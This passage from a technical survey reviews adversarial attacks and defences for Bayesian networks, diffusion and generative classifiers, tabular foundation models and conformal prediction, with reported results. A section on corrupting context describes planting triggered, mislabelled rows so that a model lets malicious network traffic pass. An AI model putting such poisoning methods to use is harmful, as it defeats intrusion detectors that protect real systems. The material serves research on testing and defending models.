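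$$\frac{P(w_1, \tilde{\mathcal{D}}_1)\, P(w_2, \tilde{\mathcal{D}}_2)}{P(w_1, \tilde{\mathcal{D}}_2)\, P(w_2, \tilde{\mathcal{D}}_1)},$$

and both conditionals must give the same value for it. The prior and the costs cancel. The learner's conditional gives $e^{2} \approx 7.4$, because the learner favours matching pairs, while the attacker's gives $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. No joint distribution can satisfy both, so the sampler has no posterior to converge to.

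A similar scheme can fail to converge. In a comment published by NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, a reviewer described the paper's game as almost the same as that of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes fake data and another tries to detect them. The reviewer also said the Bayesian treatment matched an earlier "Bayesian GAN". The statistics blogger Xi'an, in *Bayesian GANs [#2]*, tried that earlier scheme on a toy model with one parameter for each player, and the Markov chain had no stationary distribution.

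The proof does not show that the trained networks are useless, and Arce and colleagues criticise only the probability model. But the reported benefit was small. The same reviewer summarised the results on FashionMNIST and traffic signs as slightly better than those of other adversarial training methods.

### Certified bounds inside the likelihood

Wicker and colleagues (2021) put the attack inside the average, with a separate worst case for each network. Their *robust likelihood* mixes the probability of the true label on the clean input with the lowest probability an attacker can force:

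$$p_{\text{rob}}(y \mid x, w) = \lambda\, p(y \mid x, w) + (1 - \lambda) \min_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} p(y \mid x', w),$$

with $\lambda = 0.25$ in their experiments. They call this a well-defined probability, but like the pure worst case it does not add up to 1 over the labels. One can repair the model by assigning the missing probability to an extra outcome that never occurs in the data. The posterior then favours weights for which little probability is missing, which are those whose predictions an attacker cannot move much.

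*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* avoids the difficulty by using generalised Bayesian inference, where any loss can replace the negative log-likelihood. It defines a *robust posterior* as the distribution that minimises the adversarial loss plus a penalty for departing from the prior.

Wicker and colleagues replace the exact minimum with a lower bound from interval bound propagation. They take the lowest possible score for the true class and the highest possible score for every other class. If the true class can score from 2 to 4 and the only other class from 1 to 3, the bound uses 2 for the true class and 3 for the other, which gives the true class a probability of 0.27. Training that raises this bound also raises the guaranteed minimum. PGD gives no such guarantee, because it may miss the worst input and so overestimate the minimum.

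The bound is differentiable, so it works with HMC and several variational methods. Wicker and colleagues compared three kinds of training on a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. With ordinary training, they could not certify any MNIST images at radius 0.1. Training with PGD raised accuracy under PGD to about 80%, but the certified share stayed at zero. Training with the bound gave similar accuracy under PGD, and they could certify about 75% of the images for the SWAG posterior. The best certified figures were 73% for FashionMNIST at radius 0.1 and 50% for CIFAR-10 at radius 1/255.

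These radii are far larger than those BNN-DP could certify, but the certificates hold only for an average over a fixed set of sampled networks, not for the whole posterior. SWAG posteriors are also close to point predictors, and the experiments include no point network trained with the same bound. The evidence therefore supports training with certified bounds, but it does not show that the posterior provides an advantage.

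Training with the bound also changed the uncertainty estimates. Most of the ordinary CIFAR-10 BNNs were more confident about pictures of house numbers than about photographs of the classes they had learned. Training with the bound reversed this for every inference method except SWAG, and it raised the entropy on all images, including those of the learned classes.

### Treating the attacker as a random channel

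Arce and colleagues' defence framework replaces the worst-case attack, which leaves no uncertainty about what the attacker will do, with a *channel* $p(x' \mid x, w)$. This is a probability distribution over the altered input $x'$ that the model receives when the true input is $x$. The channel depends on the weights $w$ because the attacker may know them. It can be Gaussian noise, a gradient attack with random noise added, a mixture of several attacks, or a second neural network that learns to generate attacks.

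The *reactive* defence leaves training unchanged and tries to work out the clean input when a prediction is needed. It averages the network's prediction over all the inputs that could have led to $x'$:

$$p(y \mid x', \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathbb{E}_{w \mid \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x \mid x', w}\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big]\Big], \qquad p(x \mid x', w) \propto p(x' \mid x, w)\, p(x).$$

This needs a model $p(x)$ of clean inputs. Arce and colleagues use stored training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ as the only candidates. They weight each candidate in proportion to $p(x' \mid x_i, w)$, the probability that the channel turns $x_i$ into $x'$.

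Suppose the stored inputs are 0 and 2, and the network assigns them to class A with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, respectively. The channel adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the system receives 1.2. The stored inputs then have weights of 0.40 and 0.60, so the probability of class A is about 0.40. The network classifies only the stored inputs, not the received one, and the defence averages the answers using these weights.

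An *online* version gives more weight to the posterior samples under which the received input is more probable, whereas the *offline* version weights all samples equally.

Both versions take a lot of computation on images. With five posterior samples and 100 stored images, the online version took 2.47 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for an ordinary BNN prediction. On small regression datasets, it took only about five times as long as an ordinary prediction.

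### Randomised smoothing as a special case

The reactive defence reduces to randomised smoothing, a known method for point predictors, if the weights are fixed at one setting, the channel adds Gaussian noise, and the prior over clean inputs is uniform. The distribution of the clean input is then a Gaussian centred on the received input, and the prediction is the network's average output over noisy copies of the received input. The standard form of randomised smoothing instead outputs the class that the network chooses most often.

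The certificate for a smoothed network rests on a simple bound. Suppose the network chooses class A with probability $p_A$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If an attacker moves the input by a Euclidean distance $r$, that probability cannot fall below

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. The value stays above one half as long as $r < \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, no change shorter than 0.64 can alter the label. In practice one estimates $p_A$ by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The averaging that gives this protection is over inputs, with the weights fixed.

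### Averaging the likelihood over attacked inputs

The *proactive* defence of Arce and colleagues changes training instead. It assumes that each training label came from an unseen, attacked version of the input, so the likelihood of a label is an average over the channel:

$$p(y \mid x, w) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x, w)}\big[p(y \mid x', w)\big].$$

Bayes' rule then gives a robust posterior over the weights. Prediction works as in any other BNN and needs no stored data. The two defences generally give different predictions because the reactive one accounts for uncertainty about the clean input in every prediction.

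If the channel does not depend on the label, this likelihood adds up to 1 across the labels. For example, if the channel leads to probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9 for class A equally often, the likelihoods are 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. But most of the attacks in the experiments use the true label to decide how to alter the image. The label then affects the input that is supposed to generate it, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. Much of the training that Arce and colleagues ran is therefore not properly Bayesian, even though the formula is.

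Variational training needs the logarithm of the average, which is awkward to estimate from samples. Arce and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to replace it with a lower bound:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[p(y \mid x', w)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\log p(y \mid x', w)\big].$$

The same inequality separates the average loss from the loss of the average, and here the choice between them affects what the network learns. Suppose two altered versions of an image are equally likely, and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. The gradient of the loss of the average, which is the exact Bayesian objective, gives the first version nine times the weight of the second, whereas the gradient of the average loss, which is the upper bound, weights them equally. Training with the bound therefore concentrates more on failures than training with the exact objective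 would, which makes it closer to adversarial training.

Ordinary adversarial training is the limiting case in which the channel always outputs the worst permitted input, the prior is flat, and a single best setting of the weights replaces the posterior.

### Results on MNIST

Arce and colleagues applied all their defences to a small convolutional BNN fitted by variational inference. The next table gives accuracy on MNIST at a Euclidean radius of 2, or about 0.07 per pixel if the change is spread evenly. PGD took 50 steps.

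| Defence | Clean | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Adversarial training, their baseline | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| One-step attacks plus noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Mixture channel | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Learned attacker | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| Reactive, offline | 87% | 80% | 77% |
| Reactive, online | 89% | 83% | 81% |

Training with the mixture channel raised accuracy under PGD from 6% to 70% without reducing clean accuracy. The channel adds only Gaussian noise to 40% of its samples. For the rest, it takes one gradient step of radius 1 on one of three losses and then adds noise. The PGD attack was stronger than any the network had trained on and used twice the radius.

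The comparison with adversarial training is much less convincing, because Arce and colleagues trained their baseline on one-step attacks and did not test the usual method, which trains on PGD. The baseline also failed on more than half the images under the kind of one-step attack it had trained on. On the California house-price data, its error under PGD was 1.69, whereas the undefended network's was 0.43. These results suggest that the baseline's training went wrong, so its 14% is a poor estimate of what adversarial training can do.

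Adding noise to the one-step attacks raised accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67%, which accounts for most of the gain. Noise does not require a posterior. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added it to a middle layer of an ordinary network trained on FashionMNIST, shaping it to match how attacks changed that layer. Under a strong version of PGD with a radius of 0.166, the network was 55% accurate with shaped noise, 24% with unshaped noise and 0% without noise. But they do not say whether the attack averaged its gradients over the noise, and Zimmermann's re-test shows how much that can matter.

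The reactive defences had the highest accuracy under PGD, but their figures are the hardest to interpret. Arce and colleagues do not say whether the attack took the purification step into account. PGD may have attacked only the underlying network, which the defended system never runs directly on the altered image. An attacker who knew about the purification step would differentiate through its weighted average and push the image towards stored examples of another digit.

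The experiments also included a version of the PGD+ attack whose second half raised the entropy, whereas the version by Feng and colleagues lowers it. Raising the entropy can move an image back towards the decision boundary, which may be why the undefended network's accuracy was 53% under PGD+ and 6% under PGD. Good results against the entropy-raising version do not show that a defence withstands an attacker who wants the network to be confidently wrong.

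On wine quality, PGD raised the undefended network's typical error from 0.75 to 15.2. The error rose only to 1.09 for the network trained with the mixture channel and to 0.90 for the one trained with the learned attacker. The online reactive defence had an error of 1.11 with or without the attack, about 50% above the undefended network's clean error. The experiments compare ways of training a BNN and include no point predictor, and MNIST is the only image benchmark with reported accuracy.

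### Training the uncertainty as well as the label

A system that rejects uncertain inputs needs attacked errors to receive high uncertainty scores, which ordinary adversarial training does not require. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* proposes evidential adversarial training for this purpose. The model is a Dirichlet-based point predictor, whose outputs $\alpha_c$ add up to $S$. Its loss combines a term for the clean image with a term for the change under attack:

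$$-\log\frac{\alpha_y}{S} \;+\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde{\alpha})\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1, \dots, 1)\big) \;+\; \beta\, D\big(\log \alpha(x),\, \log \alpha(x')\big).$$

The first term is the usual loss on the predicted probability. The second penalizes only evidence for wrong classes, because $\tilde{\alpha}$ is $\alpha$ without the evidence for the true class. For the third, PGD searches for the input $x'$ that changes the logarithms of $\alpha$ most, as measured by a modified KL divergence $D$, and training then reduces that change. If an attack can change each logarithm by at most 0.1, it can change the total evidence by at most a factor of $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$ and any class probability by at most a factor of $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$.

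The CIFAR-10 tests used the same 34-layer network for every method and ran AutoAttack at radius 8/255. Selective performance is reported as the share of all images that the system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. For an error rate $e$, this average equals $e^2/2 + (1 - A)\,e(1 - e)$, where $A$ is the chance that a random correct answer has a lower uncertainty score than a random wrong one. The last column gives $A$, calculated from the published figures with this formula.

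| Training method, basic augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accepted errors under attack | Implied $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3% | 0.98 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.3% | 0.94 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3% | 0.93 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7% | 0.97 |

TRADES and IKL-AT are variants of adversarial training that penalise differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images. They made fewer errors than plain adversarial training, but their uncertainty scores ranked those errors less well, which is the problem evidential training was meant to solve. Evidential training made fewer errors than plain adversarial training and ranked them about as well, so its advantage over that method comes from accuracy. Its advantage over TRADES and IKL-AT comes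 from better uncertainty scores.

Part of the benefit comes from weight perturbation, a separate technique that also shifts the weights in a harmful direction during training. In tests with another kind of image augmentation, accepted errors averaged 6.7% over clean and attacked images with weight perturbation and 8.2% without it, compared with 7.9% for plain adversarial training. AutoAttack targets only the label, not the uncertainty.

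### Calibrating CLIP under attack

The CLIP model classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions, so it can handle classes for which it had no labelled examples. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found that attacks on CLIP often lowered its predictive uncertainty while changing the predicted label, as in some of the dropout tests by Feinman and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, an attack radius of 1/255 was enough to cause both effects.

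Their remedy treats CLIP's similarity scores as evidence for a Dirichlet distribution. If $s_c$ is the similarity between the image and the description of class $c$, on a scale from $-1$ to 1, then

$$\alpha_c = \exp\!\Big(\frac{s_c + 1}{0.07}\Big).$$

Training perturbs each image $x$ into an attacked version $x'$ and minimises the ordinary classification loss on $x'$ plus $\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x'))\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x)))$. The KL term keeps the attacked prediction close to the clean one in both class probabilities and total evidence. Without this term, the method is plain adversarial fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy averaged over 16 datasets, with attacks at radius 1/255.

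| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5% | – | 0.5% |
| Plain adversarial fine-tuning | 43.8% | 29.9% | 28.7% |
| With a KL term on class probabilities | 45.0% | 30.1% | 29.1% |
| With the Dirichlet term | 54.2% | 32.2% | 30.6% |
| With the Dirichlet term reversed | 36.7% | 25.0% | 24.4% |

Compared with plain fine-tuning, the method raised clean accuracy by ten points but accuracy under AutoAttack by only two. The gain depended on the direction of the KL divergence, since swapping the two distributions made the model worse than plain fine-tuning. The method also did badly on some specialised images. On satellite pictures, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3%, compared with 11.4% for plain fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's poor handling of such images, which leaves little worth preserving in the clean prediction.

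Lu and colleagues also report better calibration under AutoAttack at 2/255 than for earlier methods, meaning that confidence matched accuracy more closely. However, the absolute size of their epistemic score, $C/(\sum_c \alpha_c + C)$ for $C$ classes, has little meaning. An image with a similarity of 0 to all ten descriptions has about 1.6 million units of evidence for each class, so its score is less than one in a million. The score can still rank images by uncertainty, but its value alone cannot show that the model lacks evidence.

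### The distance from the best point predictors

The best point predictor in RobustBench's August 2025 collection has 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the standard radius of 8/255, and no Bayesian result described here comes close. Adv-BNN reached 45.4% at a slightly larger radius of 0.035, but this was measured with the attack that proved too weak on STL-10. Wicker and colleagues certified 50% robust accuracy, which is a stronger kind of result, but only at an eighth of the standard radius. Arce and colleagues did not test CIFAR-10. Evidential adversarial training reached 56.5% with its best augmentation, but it has no posterior over the weights.

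The leading point predictors are much larger than any of these BNNs, so the gap does not show that a posterior harms robustness. A direct test would be to train a posterior and a single network of the same design on the same attacked images, then attack the averaged prediction correctly. Zimmermann's re-test comes closest to this and found no clear difference.

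## Generative classifiers, prior-fitted networks and conformal prediction sets

A predictor can quantify uncertainty without a posterior over network weights. A generative classifier measures how typical an input is of each class. A prior-fitted network learns from simulated datasets to output a posterior predictive distribution directly. Conformal prediction uses an ordinary model's errors on held-out data to set how many labels each prediction includes.

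### Rejecting an input by its density

An ordinary classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, a model of the inputs in each class, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_c p(x \mid c)\,p(c).$$

Like naive Bayes spam filters, most modern generative classifiers are Bayesian about the class but not about their parameters.

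Unlike an ordinary classifier, a generative classifier models the density $p(x)$, which it can use to reject unusual inputs. Suppose inputs are single numbers, with class A normally distributed around 0 and class B around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. At $x = 12$, Bayes' rule makes class B practically certain, with odds of $e^{40}$ to 1. But 12 is eight standard deviations from the centre of B, and the density there is about $10^{-14}$ of its peak, so the system can reject the input. A logistic classifier with the same boundary would be just as certain, but it couldn't make this check because it doesn't model $p(x)$.

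An attacker can still move an input from 0 to 3, where class B is more probable and the density is typical. Rejecting low-density inputs therefore forces the attacker to imitate real examples of the wrong class. How hard that is depends on how far apart the classes are and how well the model has learned them.

### One model for each digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained a separate variational autoencoder for each of the ten digits. To classify an image, the system searches each autoencoder's latent space for the point that best reconstructs it. The search tries 8,000 random points and refines the best one with 50 gradient steps. The system usually predicts the digit whose autoencoder produced the best reconstruction.

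This design allows a simple certificate. Let the image lie at a distance $d_y$ from its reconstruction as the true digit, and at least $d_c$ from any reconstruction as another digit. A change of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ can raise the first distance to at most $d_y + \epsilon$ and lower the second to at least $d_c - \epsilon$. Ignoring a penalty on unusual latent points, the label is safe as long as

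$$\epsilon < \frac{d_c - d_y}{2}.$$

If the distances are 3 and 5, no change shorter than 1 can alter the label. The average certified radius on MNIST was 0.69, assuming the search finds the closest reconstructions.

The table gives robust accuracy after the most effective of many attacks on each image. One version of the model first rounds every pixel to black or white.

| Model | Clean | Euclidean radius 1.5 | $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
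|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Generative | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Generative, rounded pixels | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network was robust only to the kind of change it was trained on. The generative model did far better on the other two kinds, but without rounding it kept only 8% accuracy at the standard $\ell_\infty$ radius. Rounding alone gave an ordinary network 64% accuracy, so rounding probably accounts for most of the 77% in the last row.

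Many of the smallest successful changes also made the digit look ambiguous to people, which suggests that the model relies on features people recognise.

The latent search prevents an attacker from computing exact gradients. Schott and colleagues used estimated gradients, attacks that need only the predicted label, and an attack of their own that moves the image towards its best reconstruction as another digit. They acknowledge that the lack of exact gradients may have given their model an unfair advantage. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, the method classified only 54% of clean images correctly.

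### A faster version and its re-test

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, replaced the long search with ten random latent samples per class. They also proposed rejecting an input if its density $p(x)$ is low, if its joint density $p(x, y)$ with the predicted label is low, or if its class probabilities differ from those the model usually gives for that label. The last rule works for any classifier.

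At radius 0.3 on MNIST, their most robust design kept 31% accuracy under PGD but only 5% under the momentum iterative method. Attacks computed on a copy of the model did less damage than attacks using its own gradients, which they took as evidence against gradient masking. Fully generative versions were less than 50% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. To improve on this, they modelled the density of features from an ordinary pretrained network, which raised clean accuracy to about 90%.

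Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke this defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They first noticed that the random latent samples made the model misclassify a given clean image 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the model made an error.

Each class score had four terms, but only the term measuring how well the latent sample predicted the label differed much between classes. PGD on that term alone, averaged over 100 latent samples, reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 at the standard radii. The detector caught only 20% of the attacked images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although the attack had not targeted it.

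A simpler attack on the CIFAR-10 model fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. The attack alters the input until its features in the pretrained network match those of a clean image from another class. On MNIST, a joint attack succeeded 90% of the time, and every time when Tramèr and colleagues held the random samples fixed.

They tested the rule based on class probabilities, which had performed best, but not the two density rules. The density rules would probably fail on CIFAR-10 too, because they compute the density from the features, and an image whose features match a clean image's has a normal density.

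*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) proves that even a near-optimal generative classifier may fail to detect attacked inputs. In its experiments, such models were robust on MNIST but not at all robust on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes the failure to training by maximum likelihood. This is plausible because choosing among ten equally common classes takes only 3.3 bits, while describing the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image takes thousands. A model can therefore be within a few bits of the best possible likelihood and still confuse the classes.

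### Diffusion models as classifiers

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that someone has added to an image, and many such models can take the class as an extra input. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned one into a generative classifier. They add noise at many different levels and record the model's average weighted error $E_y(x)$ when it is told that the class is $y$. This error approximates $-\log p(x \mid y)$ up to a constant, so with equally common classes Bayes' rule gives

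$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E_y(x)}}{\sum_c e^{-E_c(x)}}.$$

If the error is 10 for "cat" and 12 for "dog" and there are no other classes, the probability of a cat is 0.88.

By one calculation, an optimal diffusion model would give 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but "optimal" here means having the lowest possible error on the test images as well as the training images. Such a model has in effect stored every clean test image with its label, and a slightly altered image is still closest to its own original. The result is therefore little evidence of robustness on new images.

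The trained classifier reached only 35.94% accuracy. Chen and colleagues then added a clean-up step before classification that changes each pixel by up to 8/255 to make the input more probable under the diffusion model. The table gives accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 | Euclidean radius 0.5 | Spatial distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, an earlier generative classifier | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.05% |
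| Adversarially trained network ($\ell_\infty$) | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Clean-up, then ordinary network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
| Clean-up, then diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

An ordinary network behind the same clean-up step reached 71.68%, so the step accounts for most of the $\ell_\infty$ result. The 75.67% was measured on only 512 images, which gives it a margin of error of almost four points, so it is statistically indistinguishable from the 73.71% of RobustBench's best point predictor.

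The clearest advantage is against distortions that the adversarially trained network was not trained on. But the plain diffusion classifier was exactly as accurate under spatial distortion as on clean images, so the attack apparently never succeeded, possibly because the attack itself was faulty.

An attacker who knows about the clean-up should differentiate through it, but this takes a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues could do it only for a version with one clean-up step instead of five. Robust accuracy for that version was 69.53% when the attack used exact gradients and 69.92% when it used an approximation that treats the clean-up as if it changed nothing. They infer that the approximation is also good enough for five steps. They also found that the gradients varied little between runs, which is evidence against randomness masking the gradients.

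An independent test would be useful because the robustness of diffusion-based defenses has been overestimated before. Chen and colleagues themselves reduced the robust accuracy of DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model only to clean images for an ordinary classifier, from a reported 71.29% to 44.53%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a wider re-evaluation that also found overestimated gains, and attributes them to randomness and the computation that full gradients require. Mei, Dong and Xu (2024), in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, designed a smaller diffusion classifier partly to make strong attacks on it practical.

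A related method trains a small classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model. The classifier's robust accuracy falls substantially when the attack averages gradients over the randomness, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026). That paper instead uses diffusion models to improve adversarial training, which adds no computation at prediction time.

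### Learning to output a posterior predictive distribution

Prior-fitted networks, such as TabPFN and TabICL, make predictions for tables of data. They train on simulated tables, each generated from a task drawn at random from a prior, and learn to predict a hidden label in each table. After training, the user supplies a real table of labelled rows, called the context, and a new row. The network then outputs class probabilities for the new row in one pass, without changing its weights.

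A coin example shows why this approximates Bayesian inference. Suppose the prior makes every bias of the coin equally likely. Among all simulated coins that gave three heads in four flips, the next flip is heads two thirds of the time. The network therefore gets the lowest average log loss by outputting 2/3, the posterior predictive probability, and it can do so without computing a posterior over the bias.

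Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, measured how closely trained networks match this ideal. They used a prior in which small BNNs generate the labels, so they could compute a reference prediction with 24 long sampling chains per task. The reference was slightly better than the prior-fitted network, and most of the gap came from a few inputs that are rare under the prior.

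For the priors used in practice, no such reference exists, so the study compared small, independently trained networks. On real tables, these networks still disagreed on 7.6% of predicted labels for one architecture and 3.7% for another, and more training data reduced the disagreement only slowly. The study did not test attacks, but an attacker searches for unusual inputs, where the approximation is probably weakest.

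Unlike most point predictors, a prior-fitted network accounts for uncertainty about the task without training by the user. However, it outputs only the averaged prediction, so separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty requires an additional method.

### Evasion attacks on prior-fitted networks

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two prior-fitted networks and several point predictors in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. The attack first runs a version of PGD that respects the rules of the data, such as that salaries can't be negative, and then runs a genetic search. The table gives the share of rows in the class of interest that each model still classified correctly. STG is a neural network that learns which columns to ignore.

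| Model | Credit, clean | Credit, attacked | Web addresses, clean | Web addresses, attacked | Hospital, clean | Hospital, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 97.1% | 25.2% | 70.7% | 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 96.7% | 20.2% | 75.5% | 30.5% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 67.9% | 10.3% | 97.4% | 16.3% | 80.4% | 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | 95.9% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 11.0% |
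| STG | 66.0% | 52.6% | 93.3% | 56.9% | 77.6% | 63.6% |

The prior-fitted networks were about as vulnerable as XGBoost and much more vulnerable than STG. Testing with PGD alone would have overstated TabICL's robustness, since it kept 82.9% accuracy on web addresses under PGD but the genetic search reduced this to 20.2%.

These attacks don't require access to the model's internals. Rows made to fool VIME, an ordinary neural network, reduced the accuracy of both prior-fitted networks to below 10% on the credit data. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) attacked TabPFN using only its predicted labels and succeeded on more than 95% of rows in two datasets.

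Djilani and colleagues also tried a defence that leaves the weights unchanged and replaces context rows with attacked versions that keep their correct labels. This raised accuracy under attack on the credit data from 9.9% to 41.2%, compared with 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG. Both gains should be interpreted cautiously because accuracy was measured on only one class. STG without adversarial training was right on 66.0% of the clean rows in that class, so adversarial training must have made it predict the class more often.

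Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, compared attacks with random noise of the same size on two network-traffic datasets. They computed the attacks on a copy of each model and allowed every column to change, so some altered rows may describe impossible traffic. The table shows the largest amount by which the attack's success rate exceeded that of noise.

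| Model | CIC-IDS2017 | N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 points | 54.3 points |
| TabICL | 35.1 points | 51.4 points |
| XGBoost | 38.5 points | 52.0 points |

The three models were again about equally vulnerable. On CIC-IDS2017, TabICL was also vulnerable to random noise, which at the largest radius caused errors almost as often as the attack did.

### Corrupting the context

Because a prior-fitted network reads its labelled data (the context) at prediction time, an attacker who can edit the context can change its predictions without access to the training process. Nassiri and colleagues set a few columns to an extreme value in 10 of 2,000 context rows and labelled those rows harmless. On CIC-IDS2017, TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9% of malicious rows with the same extreme values as harmless, and TabICL classified 99.7% of them as harmless. Accuracy on ordinary rows hardly changed.

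XGBoost was unaffected, but they had trained it on the clean rows, so this does not show that it resists poisoning. Other researchers have planted similar triggers in XGBoost through its training data. In a milder attack, Nassiri and colleagues could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context. They filled up to 20% of the context with rows close to the other class, and accuracy did not systematically fall.

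*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports results more favourable to TabPFN, comparing it with XGBoost on 49 datasets under eight kinds of corruption or transformation. TabPFN had the higher average score in every case, although for one transformation the difference was within the margin of error. Its lead was largest under a corruption called hub poisoning, which lowered its score from 0.854 to 0.828 and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.782. These averages indicate that TabPFN tolerates some damaged tables well, but they do not measure resistance to an attack optimised for a single row.

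### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction turns the output of any classifier into a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability, called the coverage. It needs a calibration set of labelled examples that the model did not train on. One common score for a label is $s(x, y) = 1 - p(y \mid x)$, which is high when the model gives the label a low probability.

Suppose the target is 80% coverage and the true labels of nine calibration images have the scores

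$$0.05,\; 0.10,\; 0.15,\; 0.20,\; 0.30,\; 0.40,\; 0.55,\; 0.70,\; 0.85.$$

If a new image comes from the same source, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-smallest calibration score, 0.70. This score becomes the threshold $\tau$, and the prediction set contains every label with a score of at most 0.70, or a probability of at least 0.30.

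The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate and its weights have no posterior, but the new image must come from the same source as the calibration images. An attack violates this condition. If an attacker can raise the true label's score by 0.20, the label stays in the set only if its original score was at most 0.50. Six of the nine calibration images have scores that low, so coverage would fall to roughly 60%.

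### Enlarging the threshold

If no attack within the radius can raise a score by more than $M$, the threshold $\tau + M$ restores the guarantee. Every label in the ordinary set of the clean image is then also in the larger, robust set of the attacked image. The table applies this to the example with $M = 0.20$, so the robust set contains every label with probability at least 0.10. The true label is "cat" in each row.

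| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Ordinary set | Robust set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous image | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | cat, dog | cat, dog |
| Same image, attacked | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | dog | cat, dog |
| Clear image | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 | cat | cat, dog, fox |

The robust set still contains the true label under attack, but the set for the clear image, which was not attacked, grows from one label to three. If $M$ were 0.30 or more, the threshold would reach 1 and every set would contain every label.

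The remaining problem is to find a valid $M$ for a neural network. Gendler and colleagues solved it in 2021 with randomised smoothing. As *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains, their method averages the score over Gaussian noise $\delta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ and transforms the result:

$$\tilde{s}(x, y) = \Phi^{-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[s(x + \delta, y)\big]\Big).$$

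For any network, a change of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ can alter $\tilde{s}$ by at most $\epsilon/\sigma$, so $M = \epsilon/\sigma$. If $\epsilon$ is half of $\sigma$, an average score of 0.30 can rise to at most 0.49. More noise makes $M$ smaller, but it also makes the scores less informative, which tends to enlarge the sets.

### The flaw in the sampled guarantee

The proof needs the exact average over the noise, but a program can only estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies. Yan and colleagues (2024) found that the guarantee does not hold for these estimates. To account for the sampling error, they raise the threshold further and lower each test score.

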